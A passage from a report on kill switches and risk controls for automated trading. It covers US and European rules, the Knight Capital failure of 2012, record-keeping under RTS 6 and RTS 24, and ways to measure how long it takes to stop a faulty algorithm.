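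Kill switches appear only in the CFTC's explanation of the rule, as one of the tools that exchanges and traders had already adopted. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the CFTC had cited CME's kill switch as an existing practice consistent with the principles. An exchange can choose other controls if its choice is reasonable. The CFTC argued that a fixed list of controls would go out of date and that exchanges understand their own markets best. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who cast the only vote against the rule, replied that the principles merely codified what exchanges already did. He also complained that the CFTC had withdrawn Regulation AT before its staff could study how such controls performed on 20 April 2020, when the price of a US oil future fell below zero for the first time.

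The duty to notify depends on harm to the market, so notifications don't show how often automated trading fails. The CFTC says that if a firm's program floods an exchange with messages and the exchange halts the product only briefly, this may not count as a disruption, let alone a significant one. The exchange also has nothing to report if a trader kills a faulty algorithm before it affects anyone else.

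Exchanges also have discretion over what counts as a market disruption. In 2011 CME disciplined a trading firm after one malfunction caused its system to sell Nasdaq index futures and another set off rapid buying of oil futures. CME later argued that such events were not necessarily market disruptions, because others could still trade. The CFTC answered that it would probably treat them as disruptions if they moved prices materially away from the market and forced the exchange to cancel numerous trades. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned that letting each exchange use its own definition would undermine comparisons between exchanges. That objection seems right for anyone hoping to build a benchmark from the notifications.

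### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's requirements for brokers have changed little. In September 2025 the SEC moved to extend the Market Access Rule's paperwork requirements, and PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025) describes the extension as a continuation of the existing rules.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, published its latest annual oversight report in December 2025. The report's market-integrity topics include market access, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. For each topic, FINRA (2025) summarises noteworthy findings from its supervision and describes effective practices it has seen at firms. The findings can alert brokers to common failings, but they cannot give an activation rate because FINRA selects them for being noteworthy.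 FINRA's earlier guidance, *Market Access Rule*, recommends that brokers test their controls periodically and base the chief executive's certification on the results.

Floor brokers, who trade in person at NYSE, often act for another member firm under that firm's identifier. They could use NYSE's kill switch and a few of its preset limits for such trading until 2025, when NYSE removed that power to simplify its rule. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), both floor brokers and member firms then asked for it back, arguing that floor brokers see the market change in real time and can adjust limits promptly. In February 2026 NYSE filed to restore the power and extend it to nearly all its controls, if the member firm designates the floor broker to use them. NYSE planned to make the change by the end of June.

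Sharing these controls could conflict with the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) if a member firm relied on them for compliance, because the rule requires the firm to have exclusive control. NYSE avoids this conflict by offering its controls as an optional supplement to each firm's own, and the exchange's rule states that they "are not designed for compliance with Rule 15c3-5". SEC staff allow brokers to add outside controls that they do not exclusively control, as long as the required ones are in place. A member firm might therefore never use NYSE's kill switch, and a count of activations at the exchange would leave out every fault that the firm stopped with its own systems.

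## Knight Capital's 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, some of it for customers and some with its own money. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them.

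### How a discontinued program started running again

The fault was in an order router called SMARS, which took parent orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent child orders to trading venues. NYSE was due to open a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers.

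Knight switched on the new code with a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an old program, Power Peg. A flagged order would start Power Peg on any server that still had it and lacked the new code.

By then Power Peg was also defective. When Knight still used it, a counter tallied the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing ran Power Peg.

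Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer had ordered 500 shares, a server with the new code would buy 500 and stop, while the eighth would keep buying. Another part of Knight's platform recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

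### Ninety-seven e-mails before the market opened

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., as the router processed customers' orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began generating e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event if it had had a procedure for monitoring such messages.

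In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw doubts that the warning was as clear as it now looks. He asks whether the system had sent such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them, questions the SEC did not address. Staff who had seen hundreds of harmless error messages would have had little reason to open these. A message that Power Peg was disabled could also have seemed unremarkable, because Knight had retired it nine years earlier.

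### What the router did after 9:30

The faulty code processed 212 small retail orders. The router sent millions of child orders from these, which led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Each customer order led to an average of nearly 19,000 executions, and the average execution was about 100 shares. A limit on the size of single orders would not have blocked trades that small.

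Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

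The averages below come from dividing the SEC's totals by 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds.

| Quantity | Total | Average over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | Over 4 million | About 1,480 a second |
| Gross positions (unwanted purchases plus unwanted sales) | $6.65 billion | About $2.5 million a second |
| Eventual loss | Over $460 million | About $10 million a minute |

The pace of trading was uneven. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced) compares NYSE's trading volume that morning with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, then fell sharply and was almost back to normal by 10:15. These figures cover all stocks on the exchange, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's own trading.

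The loss-per-minute figure needs more caution than the other two. Knight did not lose $10 million in each minute the router ran, because the loss depended on the prices at which the firm later closed its positions. Popper (2012) used the figure the day after the failure, when Knight's first estimate of the loss was $440 million.

Knight had traded out of the entire position by 2 August, according to a company statement in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy, at a discount, the shares Knight had accumulated. In its third-quarter results, Knight put the cost at $461.1 million, including related expenses. Trading losses made up $457.6 million of that, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

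Knight could undo almost none of the trading. NYSE cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% away from the price at the start of trading, and Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reported that trades in only six of the 140 securities the exchange reviewed met this threshold. Knight also asked the SEC for an exemption that would have reduced the number of mistaken trades it had to buy back, but the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that the request failed. On 6 August a group of investors put $400 million into Knight in return for most of the company.

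### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up when the market opened. NYSE officials phoned the firm at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Both the firm and the exchange therefore knew something was wrong for most of the 45 minutes.

The unwanted shares went into Knight's "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an open customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At its average pace, the router would have exceeded the limit in about 0.8 seconds. Trading was slower at the start, but at a tenth of that pace it would still have taken only about eight seconds.

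An automatic block at $2 million might have been too strict for a firm of Knight's size, since the account held positions from several sources and could perhaps have reached that limit on a busy day. But the limit could have been much looser and still worked. At its average pace, the router would have crossed $100 million in about 40 seconds.

Knight had no automatic block, so it depended on people watching a screen. Its main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after trades were made and raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know each one to see that a position had exceeded it. During heavy trading, PMON lagged and gave inaccurate reports. The 33 Account held a mixture of positions, which made it harder for staff to work out where the new ones were coming from.

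Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them applied before orders reached the router, where the fault was. The SEC found that Knight did not adequately check the orders leaving the router. Comparing the 212 orders that entered it with the millions that left would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Knight limited the router's orders to prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this limit did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212.

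Market-wide safeguards did not help either. The Industry Working Group (2012), which brought together exchanges, brokers and investment firms after the failure, explained that prices had not moved far enough to trigger the circuit breakers on individual stocks before serious harm occurred. The rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades were of little use for the same reason.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident or for halting the router if it malfunctioned. According to Bloomberg News, staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

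The team made the problem worse when it tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming flagged orders triggered it there too, as they had on the eighth server. This may explain the peak in volume at 9:58, but the SEC does not say when the team made the change.

Allspaw points out in Kitchen Soap that returning to the last working version is a normal response when new software fails. That seems fair, and is a good reason to disconnect a trading system before trying to repair it. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the same mistaken repair would have wasted time without losing money.

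### Two starting points, two latencies

The SEC says the faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes. If it began at the 9:30 open, it ended at about 10:15. The override latency, measured from the first bad execution, was therefore about 45 minutes.

The same incomplete installation triggered the first e-mail, which arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. The latency was about 134 minutes when measured from that e-mail.

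Both figures are defensible, because the router did damage for 45 minutes and for 134 minutes Knight had information that could have led it to the fault. The measurement could start earlier, on the day the technician missed the eighth server, but the SEC does not give the date.

Anyone comparing firms would have to fix the starting point in advance. Counting from the first warning makes Knight look three times as slow as counting from the first bad trade. Starting from the first warning would also penalise firms for having warnings. If Knight's systems had sent no e-mails, only the shorter figure would be available, although the firm would have been less well protected.

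The end of the period is uncertain. Early press reports said the trading lasted more than half an hour, and volume was falling sharply after 9:58. If most of the bad orders stopped soon after that, the latency from the first bad trade was closer to 30 minutes than to 45.

The public record also does not show whether Knight or NYSE finally stopped the router, even though this is the best-documented failure of its kind. The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, as quoted by Slashdot, said that NYSE had to call Knight several times before NYSE decided to shut the firm off. Knight said that the problem affected only orders it sent to NYSE, so cutting that connection could have been enough to stop the trading. But the SEC describes the router as sending orders to several "trading centers", and does not say who ended the trading or how.

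### The violations and the penalty

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, to settle SEC charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

The most serious findings concerned missing controls. Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router and no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders. It also lacked adequate procedures for installing new code, preventing old code from running, and responding to incidents.

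Other violations concerned documentation and reviews. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and in places inaccurate. When Knight first assessed its compliance in 2011, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

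Knight also broke the rules on short selling, which is selling shares the seller does not own. Brokers must label such orders as short sales and must have borrowed the shares or have good reason to think they can borrow them. The router's mistaken sales met neither condition.

Besides the fine, the SEC censured Knight and ordered it to hire an independent consultant to review how Knight developed and installed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its capital thresholds automatically blocked orders.

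Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to produce live price quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

In a Kitchen Soap post, Allspaw objects that the SEC's order compares Knight's conduct with the rules but does not explain why Knight's staff acted as they did. He argues that the meaning of words such as "adequate" and "reasonably designed" depends on the outcome, since the same controls would have passed as adequate the day before. This is a good argument about the e-mails and the attempted repair, where the right choice is obvious mainly in hindsight. It is weaker on the capital threshold because, as a reader of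 the post replied, the SEC had already called for such limits in 2010.

### Whether Knight lacked a kill switch

Many people concluded at the time that Knight had needed a kill switch. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC may take stock market tip from Australia* (2012) reported that Australia's regulator had just proposed requiring one, and quoted CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton, who wanted kill switches "in case the programs go feral". Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight normally had a simple command to halt trading at once. Jamil Nazarali, an executive at the trading firm Citadel, told Markets Media that a kill switch must have been missing or broken.

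The SEC did not mention a kill switch in its order, but it wrote that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This criticizes the firm's instructions more than its equipment. Knight already had an automatic stop for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which shut them down when their losses or profits went beyond set limits, but it had not applied anything similar to the router.

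A kill switch that only cancelled open orders would have done little while the router kept sending more. Knight needed to block new orders, and someone had to decide to do that.

If positions and losses had grown at a steady rate, cutting off the router at 9:35, when NYSE is said to have called, would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions and a loss of about $50 million. The true figures would probably have been lower because trading started slowly. A capital threshold linked to the router could have stopped it within seconds or minutes, before anyone had to interpret a screen. A faster decision would therefore have reduced the loss, but Knight's more basic failure was that its limits could not block orders and its staff had no instructions to stop first and investigate afterwards.

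The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) names four controls that might have contained the loss: limits on the number of orders in a given period, on the position a firm can build up in a day, and on losses, plus a kill switch. The three limits can work automatically.

In October 2012 the SEC held a public discussion with technology executives. Most supported kill switches in principle, but some worried about automatic stops. According to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012), Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade argued that exchanges and market makers should sometimes talk before anyone cut off a firm, because a sudden automatic shutdown could destabilise trading. Panellists also wanted several layers of thresholds and time to explain themselves before a switch was triggered, according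 to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*.

People who stop a system by hand face a different problem, since others may blame them for it. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight with NYSE, which deliberately halted its own trading for several hours in July 2015 after discovering a fault. Critics had said Knight should have stopped at once, yet a New York Times opinion piece dismissed NYSE's halt as an unnecessary response to an ordinary glitch. Staff who expect that kind of reaction have a reason to look for the cause before disconnecting anything.

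The Industry Working Group proposed a compromise between automatic stops and human judgement. Each exchange would add up the sizes of a firm's net positions in all stocks, whether long or short, so a firm with $600 of one share and a $400 short position in another would have an exposure of $1,000. The exchange would alert the firm at set percentages of its limit. The firm could then check why its exposure was rising and raise the limit if the trading was genuine. If the firm did nothing and exceeded the limit, the exchange would stop it trading until an authorised person confirmed by voice that it could resume.

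If Knight had traded on a single exchange with a $1 billion limit and an alert at $500 million, the alert would have come after about three and a half minutes at the router's average pace. Staff would have had about another three and a half minutes to investigate. The exchange would have shut the firm off before 9:37, even if staff were still searching for the cause.

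## What is recorded when a control fires, and who holds the record

Knight's failure produced records of more than 4 million trades, but the SEC's published order does not establish who finally stopped the router or exactly when. An activation record would have shown both.

Regulators require these controls, but in Europe neither RTS 6, the European Commission's standard for trading firms, nor RTS 7, its standard for venues, requires anyone to log or report each use of a kill switch. Firms and venues do keep detailed records of orders, including cancellations, and regulators can obtain these on request. Without a firm's own logs, an investigator would usually have to infer an activation from the cancelled orders.

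### What trading firms keep

High-frequency firms have the most detailed record-keeping duty. These firms use very fast connections, send large numbers of messages and let their systems place orders without a person deciding on each one. Article 28 of RTS 6 requires them to record every order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. The record includes the exact time of the decision to trade, the person or algorithm responsible for it, the time of each message from the venue, and a code for each event after the order is sent, such as a trade or a cancellation. Other firms have a general duty to keep order records, but not in this format.

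If a high-frequency firm used its kill functionality on 3,000 orders, its records would show 3,000 cancellations. The format does not link them to one another or to a single decision. One field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing an order, but it applies only to orders that trade. A free-text field for instructions and feedback between the firm and the venue could hold an explanation, but nobody is required to write one, and free-text entries are hard to count.

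RTS 6 spells out what a firm must record when it makes a material change to its kill switch, but not what it must record when the switch is used. For every material change to its trading software, a firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. ESMA's 2026 briefing includes changes to kill-switch logic, thresholds and alert triggers among its examples of material changes.

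Brokers that give clients direct electronic access must keep something closer to an activation record. Article 21(5) requires them to record their clients' orders, modifications and cancellations, the alerts from their monitoring systems, and any changes to their filters. If a broker's system raises an alert about a client's algorithm at 10:04:05 and the broker finishes cancelling the client's orders at 10:07:02, its records should contain both times, just under three minutes apart. They would also show whether the broker had loosened a filter the week before.

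Those records might not show when the fault began, or whether a person or a preset limit triggered the cancellations. Article 21(5) does not set a format for the alerts. It also covers only clients with direct access, so it does not require a firm trading its own money to keep its alerts.

In their annual self-assessment, firms must consider, among other criteria, the number of algorithms they run and the number of orders they submit, adjust, cancel and execute. Any of these could serve as the exposure measure in an activation rate, but the criteria do not include the number of activations.

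ESMA expects firms to record how often their pre-trade controls trigger, and these counts come closest to that number. It also expects indicators of how well the controls work to be "systematically available", so that firms can spot risky practices and unsuitable limits. These expectations are non-binding and do not cover the kill functionality, and ESMA does not ask firms to send the figures to regulators.

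Even a firm that follows the briefing may have few records useful to a researcher studying speed. It could meet the minimum by recording only that its price limit triggered 412 times in March. That total would not show when the limit triggered each time, whether the orders were mistakes, or what anyone did next. The firm would have to record the time and outcome of each event to answer those questions.

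Many firms probably keep logs of kill-switch activations, since trading systems commonly record users' commands. RTS 6 also gives firms reasons to keep them, because it requires firms to monitor people with critical access to their systems so that those people's actions can be traced, and to have market-abuse surveillance that can replay past orders and trades. A firm could probably list its own kill-switch activations over the past year. Another firm might define an activation differently, and RTS 6 does not say how long firms should keep these records.

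### What trading venues keep

Venues keep their own records of the same events. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), known as RTS 24, requires each venue to keep the details of every order and to supply them in a standard format when its regulator asks. Because the main purpose is to detect market abuse, the venue records which member sent the order, for which client, and which person or algorithm was responsible for it. It also records each later event affecting the order with a four-letter code. Four of these codes could appear when someone uses a kill switch.

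| Code | What happened | Emergency use it could cover | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAME | The member cancelled its order | A firm's own kill functionality | Every ordinary cancellation by a member |
| CAMO | The venue cancelled the order | A venue's kill after it suspends a member | Automatic protection for market makers |
| REMH | Venue staff changed the order | Urgent cancellation for a member with IT problems | Any other manual change by venue staff |
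| REMO | The venue rejected the order | New orders that arrive after a block | Orders that fail any of the venue's checks |

None of these codes separates an emergency cancellation from an ordinary one. REMH comes closest, because its definition mentions a member that has IT problems and needs its orders cancelled urgently. But REMH belongs to a group of codes for changes to an order, and the venue also has CAMO for cancellations, so two venues could reasonably code the same emergency differently.

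CAME is the least informative of the four codes and probably the most common in a real emergency, since firms are supposed to stop their own algorithms. Market makers cancel and replace orders all day as prices move, and those cancellations have the same code as ones from a kill switch. The code is also the same whether a trader overrode the algorithm or a preset limit cancelled the orders automatically.

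RTS 24 may already offer a remedy, because it lets venues add their own four-character codes. A venue could use one to mark orders that it cancelled with its own kill functionality, and could ask members to flag cancellations that came from theirs. Venues would have to agree on one code and on when to use it for the results to be comparable.

The times in these records are precise enough for any study of human reactions. Venues must time-stamp almost every event with the clock of the matching engine, the system that pairs buyers with sellers, in a format that allows for microseconds (millionths of a second). The 2017 clock standard, to which RTS 24 refers, required the fastest venues to stay within 100 microseconds of official time. But venues time only what happens to orders, such as when an order leaves the book. They have no record of when a trader noticed the problem or decided to act.

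The European Commission's RTS 7 adds little about individual activations. Venues must keep their policies on suspensions, cancellations and members' kill functionality for five years, but this requirement covers the policies rather than each use of them. For circuit breakers, venues must also keep records of how the mechanisms operate. They must immediately tell the public and their regulator about severe trading interruptions that market volatility did not cause. Stopping one member's algorithm would seldom qualify, because other members could keep trading.

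### Order records under revision

The EU and the UK have both reconsidered their order records since 2024. Neither revision seems likely to produce a log of activations.

ESMA consulted on changes to RTS 24 in October 2024. One proposal would have added a time stamp for cancelled transactions (trades that had already taken place), but none would have added a code for emergency cancellations of orders. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025), which also covers RTS 24, says respondents suggested adding a new flag to the existing list of event codes instead of creating another field. That approach would suit kill switches well. One respondent wanted to remove the field that identifies market-making orders, because firms find it hard to fill in. Without that field, it would be harder to tell a market maker's routine withdrawal from an emergency one.

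In June 2025 ESMA decided to leave RTS 24 unchanged for now, to spare firms the cost of repeated changes. It is reviewing the EU's overlapping reporting rules together and must report by March 2028 on how far they could be combined. The European Commission wants to cut companies' reporting burden by at least 25%. A new duty to report kill-switch use would add to that burden, although an extra code in an existing field would cost firms much less than a separate report.

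The UK has gone further. The FCA's consultation included a proposal to replace RTS 22 to 24 with rules in its own handbook, according to Wiles in Financial Institutions News. The final rules followed in 2026, and firms have until 3 April 2028 to implement them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final rules on improving the UK transaction reporting regime*. The reform is mainly meant to simplify reporting. The FCA's policy statement, *PS26/15*, cuts the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52, and the FCA expects firms to save more than £100 million a year.

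Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code, NPEX, that lets venues show a human made an investment or execution decision without identifying that person. The code covers decisions to trade, so it will not show who stopped an algorithm. A similar code for cancellations could distinguish human overrides from automatic stops without identifying the trader, which might make firms less reluctant to use it.

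### What European regulators can obtain

Regulators can legally ask for more than they routinely receive. Under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, a national regulator may require a firm to describe its algorithmic strategies, trading limits, main controls and testing, either regularly or case by case. The regulator may also ask for further information about the firm's algorithmic trading at any time. The firm must keep records sufficient for the regulator to check its compliance.

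A regulator could argue that this last duty already covers kill-switch use, since it can hardly judge whether a firm responds to problems in a timely manner without knowing when the firm responded. A firm could reply that the detailed record-keeping duties in RTS 6 do not include a log of activations. The regulator could avoid this dispute by telling firms in advance what to record, since if it asks only afterwards it will get whatever each firm happened to keep.

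The FCA used this power in its 2025 review of ten trading firms, which included a data request. In response to a later freedom-of-information request from a member of the public, the FCA released a copy of the data request and disclosed that it had used attestations with two firms (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). An attestation is a formal confirmation from a firm. The FCA used attestations here to make sure that the two firms made progress towards meeting the requirements.

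The FCA also replied that it had made no further data requests since completing the review. It had promised to keep assessing firms' controls, but the reply suggests that it did not immediately start collecting figures regularly to do so. The reply is weak evidence about the longer term, because it answers a request from September 2025 and the FCA had published its findings only on 21 August.

Regulators also receive reports of incidents. The law firm CMS's summary *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* refers to 170 operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025. Third parties such as suppliers were the root cause of 26%. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to report major technology incidents since January 2025.

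A runaway algorithm could lead to such a report, which in a serious case might give the times of the fault and the response. But the duty to report depends on how serious the incident is, so these reports, like the famous failures, will include too few quick and successful interventions. They will also cover many failures unrelated to trading algorithms.

Automated reporting could eventually make regular collection cheaper. In *FCA tests automated data feeds as part of shift to AI-driven supervision*, Jakubowski (2026) reported in March that the FCA was testing direct data feeds between firms and the regulator. These feeds could carry activation counts as easily as other data, once someone had defined an activation.

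### Records in the United States

The Market Access Rule requires a broker to keep its supervisory procedures and a written description of its risk controls with its books and records, in line with Rule 17a-4, the SEC's general rule on how long brokers must retain documents. These documents describe how the controls are supposed to work. An inspector would probably also need the broker's system logs to learn how often a control had blocked an order.

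Exchanges have more direct evidence when they operate the switch themselves. The Nasdaq-group options exchange should be able to time the start and end of a stoppage, because its system confirms each kill request and its staff must let the member back in. NYSE could tell which stops were overrides without studying the cancelled orders if its internal logs keep the distinction its rule makes between automatic and firm-directed actions.

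US regulators can also use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database to which brokers and exchanges report the history of each order in US shares and listed options, including cancellations. If a firm withdrew its orders from ten exchanges within a second, a regulator could see the whole withdrawal in one place, whereas European venues hold their records separately. The US database does not cover futures, so it would not show the futures trades in a strategy that trades shares against index futures.

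### Reconstructing an activation from order data

A regulator without a log of kill switch activations could look for traces of them in order records. A sudden stop should produce a burst of cancellations across many instruments, then a period with no orders, then a restart. The method below is a proposed way to find that pattern using the fields in RTS 24, and the figures are invented.

Start with one member's orders at one venue on one day. For each moment, calculate how many orders the member has open by adding new orders and subtracting those that have traded, expired or been cancelled. Then search for short periods in which nearly all of the open orders disappear through cancellation. A useful measure is the cancellation share:

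cancellation share = orders cancelled during the period ÷ orders open at its start

Suppose the member has 1,200 open orders in 85 different stocks at 10:07:00. During the next 0.4 seconds the venue records 1,176 cancellations, and the other 24 orders trade before the cancellation reaches them. The cancellation share is 98%. A market maker updating its prices might also cancel 98% of its orders, but it would send new ones almost at once.

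The next step is to measure how long the member stops sending messages. If it sends nothing until 10:31, and its longest gap on an ordinary morning is two seconds, the pause is very unusual. The restart provides further evidence, because a firm that has just had a fault may resume with fewer instruments, smaller orders or one algorithm missing. The records identify the algorithm responsible for each order, so they can show whether one is missing.

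The search should then cover other venues. If the same firm's orders disappeared from four venues within a few seconds, one decision very likely caused all four bursts, and the investigator should count them as one activation. This step is harder in Europe because each venue answers to its own national regulator. Sending order data directly to ESMA, as one respondent to its consultation suggested, would help. A regulator can also ask a high-frequency firm for its own records, which under RTS 6 must cover the orders it sends to every venue.

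Estimating override latency also requires a starting time, which is the weakest part of the method. Suppose the algorithm's order rate jumped from 40 to 900 a minute at 9:58:20. If the fault started then, the override latency was about 8 minutes 40 seconds. But the jump may have been a sensible reaction to news, and the fault may have started at 10:03, which would make the latency about four minutes. Order data alone may not show which is right. The end of the stop is much easier to time, because the venue records the last cancellation.

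People outside the regulators and venues could not easily do any of this, because public market data generally shows orders being added and removed without naming the member. An observer cannot tell whether 1,176 cancellations came from one firm or fifty.

### Events that look like a kill switch

Several ordinary events produce a similar pattern, and the order records can rule out only some of them.

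| Event | Why it resembles an activation | What could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | The venue cancels the firm's orders, and the firm is silent until it reconnects | The venue's connection logs |
| Market maker withdraws before scheduled news | Quotes in many instruments disappear together | The market-making field and the time of the announcement |
| Automatic protection for a market maker | The venue cancels many quotes at once | The CAMO code, the market-making field and a run of trades just before |
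| Trading halt | Firms withdraw orders and wait | The trading-phase field, and similar behaviour by other members |
| Planned restart of a firm's software | All orders disappear and return later | The firm's record of software changes |
| End of the trading day | The order book empties | The code for expired orders and the trading-phase field |

A lost connection is probably the hardest explanation to exclude. RTS 7 requires members to test that their systems handle cancel-on-disconnect correctly, but RTS 24 has no field that shows which connection an order used or whether that connection failed. A malfunction can also lead to a lost connection, either because the fault breaks the connection or because an engineer stops the algorithm by disconnecting the server instead of using the kill functionality.

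Ordinary cancellation commands raise a similar difficulty. A trader who dislikes market conditions may use them to cancel every open order, and the venue would record the same codes, followed by the same gap in order activity. Whether this counts as an override depends on the trader's reason, which the venue does not know.

Real activations are probably rare, so even a low rate of false matches can produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose a regulator examines 200 firms over 250 trading days, which makes 50,000 firm-days, and that 50 of those firm-days contain a real activation. A search that finds 90% of the real activations and wrongly flags 1% of the other firm-days would produce 45 real matches and about 500 false ones, so only about one flagged firm-day in twelve would be genuine. If the search wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other firm-days, nearly half of the flagged firm-days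 would be genuine.

### Activations that leave no such trace

The method would also miss some real activations. An algorithm that sends orders to trade immediately may have almost nothing in the order book when someone stops it. The only sign is that its orders cease, which also happens whenever an algorithm finishes its work. A shutdown of Knight's router might have been hard to detect this way, though the router's extraordinary trading volume would have been obvious.

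A stop that affects one algorithm is harder to detect than one that affects the whole firm. If a firm runs twelve algorithms and cancels the orders of only one, it may cancel just 5% of its orders, and it never stops sending new ones. A study that looked only for firms that stopped sending orders would therefore find those that had to stop everything and miss those with more precise controls. An investigator could search each algorithm separately, but this creates many more chances for a false match.

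The trigger statistics that ESMA expects firms to collect are the natural source for counting a firm's hard blocks. Venue records can't provide this count, because the blocked orders never reach the venue.

A regulator could test the reconstruction by asking a few firms for the exact times of every activation they know of, including drills and false alarms. It could then search the venues' records without looking at those times, and count how many of the activations the search found and how many false positives it produced. Ten firms might not have enough activations in a year for a reliable test, so the request would probably have to cover several years, as far back as the firms' logs allow.

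## How long it takes to stop a faulty algorithm

Even if order records can be used to measure override latency reliably, the total does not show what caused the delay. One firm might take ten minutes because nobody read an alert, and another might take just as long because its kill switch failed three times. Better monitoring would help only the first firm.

### Six times and five intervals

Six time stamps are enough to divide the delay in stopping a faulty algorithm into stages. Some appear in order data, and the others exist only if the firm logs them.

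| Time | Event | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | The fault begins | Order data, if an investigator can identify the first bad order |
| t₁ | A system raises an alert | The firm's monitoring log |
| t₂ | A person notices the problem | Phone recordings, messages or the person's memory |
| t₃ | Someone decides to stop the algorithm | Notes of the incident, if anyone made them |
| t₄ | Someone gives the command | The firm's log of user commands |
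| t₅ | The last bad order leaves the market | Order data |

Override latency is the sum of the intervals between them:

L = t₅ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄)

From left to right, these are the times for detection, attention, decision, command and cancellation. The five-second alert rule in RTS 6 covers only part of the detection time.

The middle time stamps cancel out in the sum, so a regulator with good order data can calculate the total without them. The first order cancellation in a burst also gives a fair estimate of t₄. But the regulator cannot tell from order data whether the firm spent the preceding ten minutes unaware of the fault or arguing about it.

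If the algorithm keeps sending orders after the first cancellations, the measured time has to include the period until the last of those orders is no longer open. Otherwise a firm could appear quick by cancelling one batch while its algorithm sent the next.

The trader's decision to stop the algorithm is the hardest event to time because nothing records it. A practical compromise would be to log the click that acknowledges an alert as t₂ and the stop command as t₄, and treat the time between them as one interval. This loses some detail, but two firms could measure the interval in the same way.

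### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give an unusually detailed timeline of one such failure, at Citigroup's London trading business. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. Together, the two UK regulators fined the business about £61.6 million.

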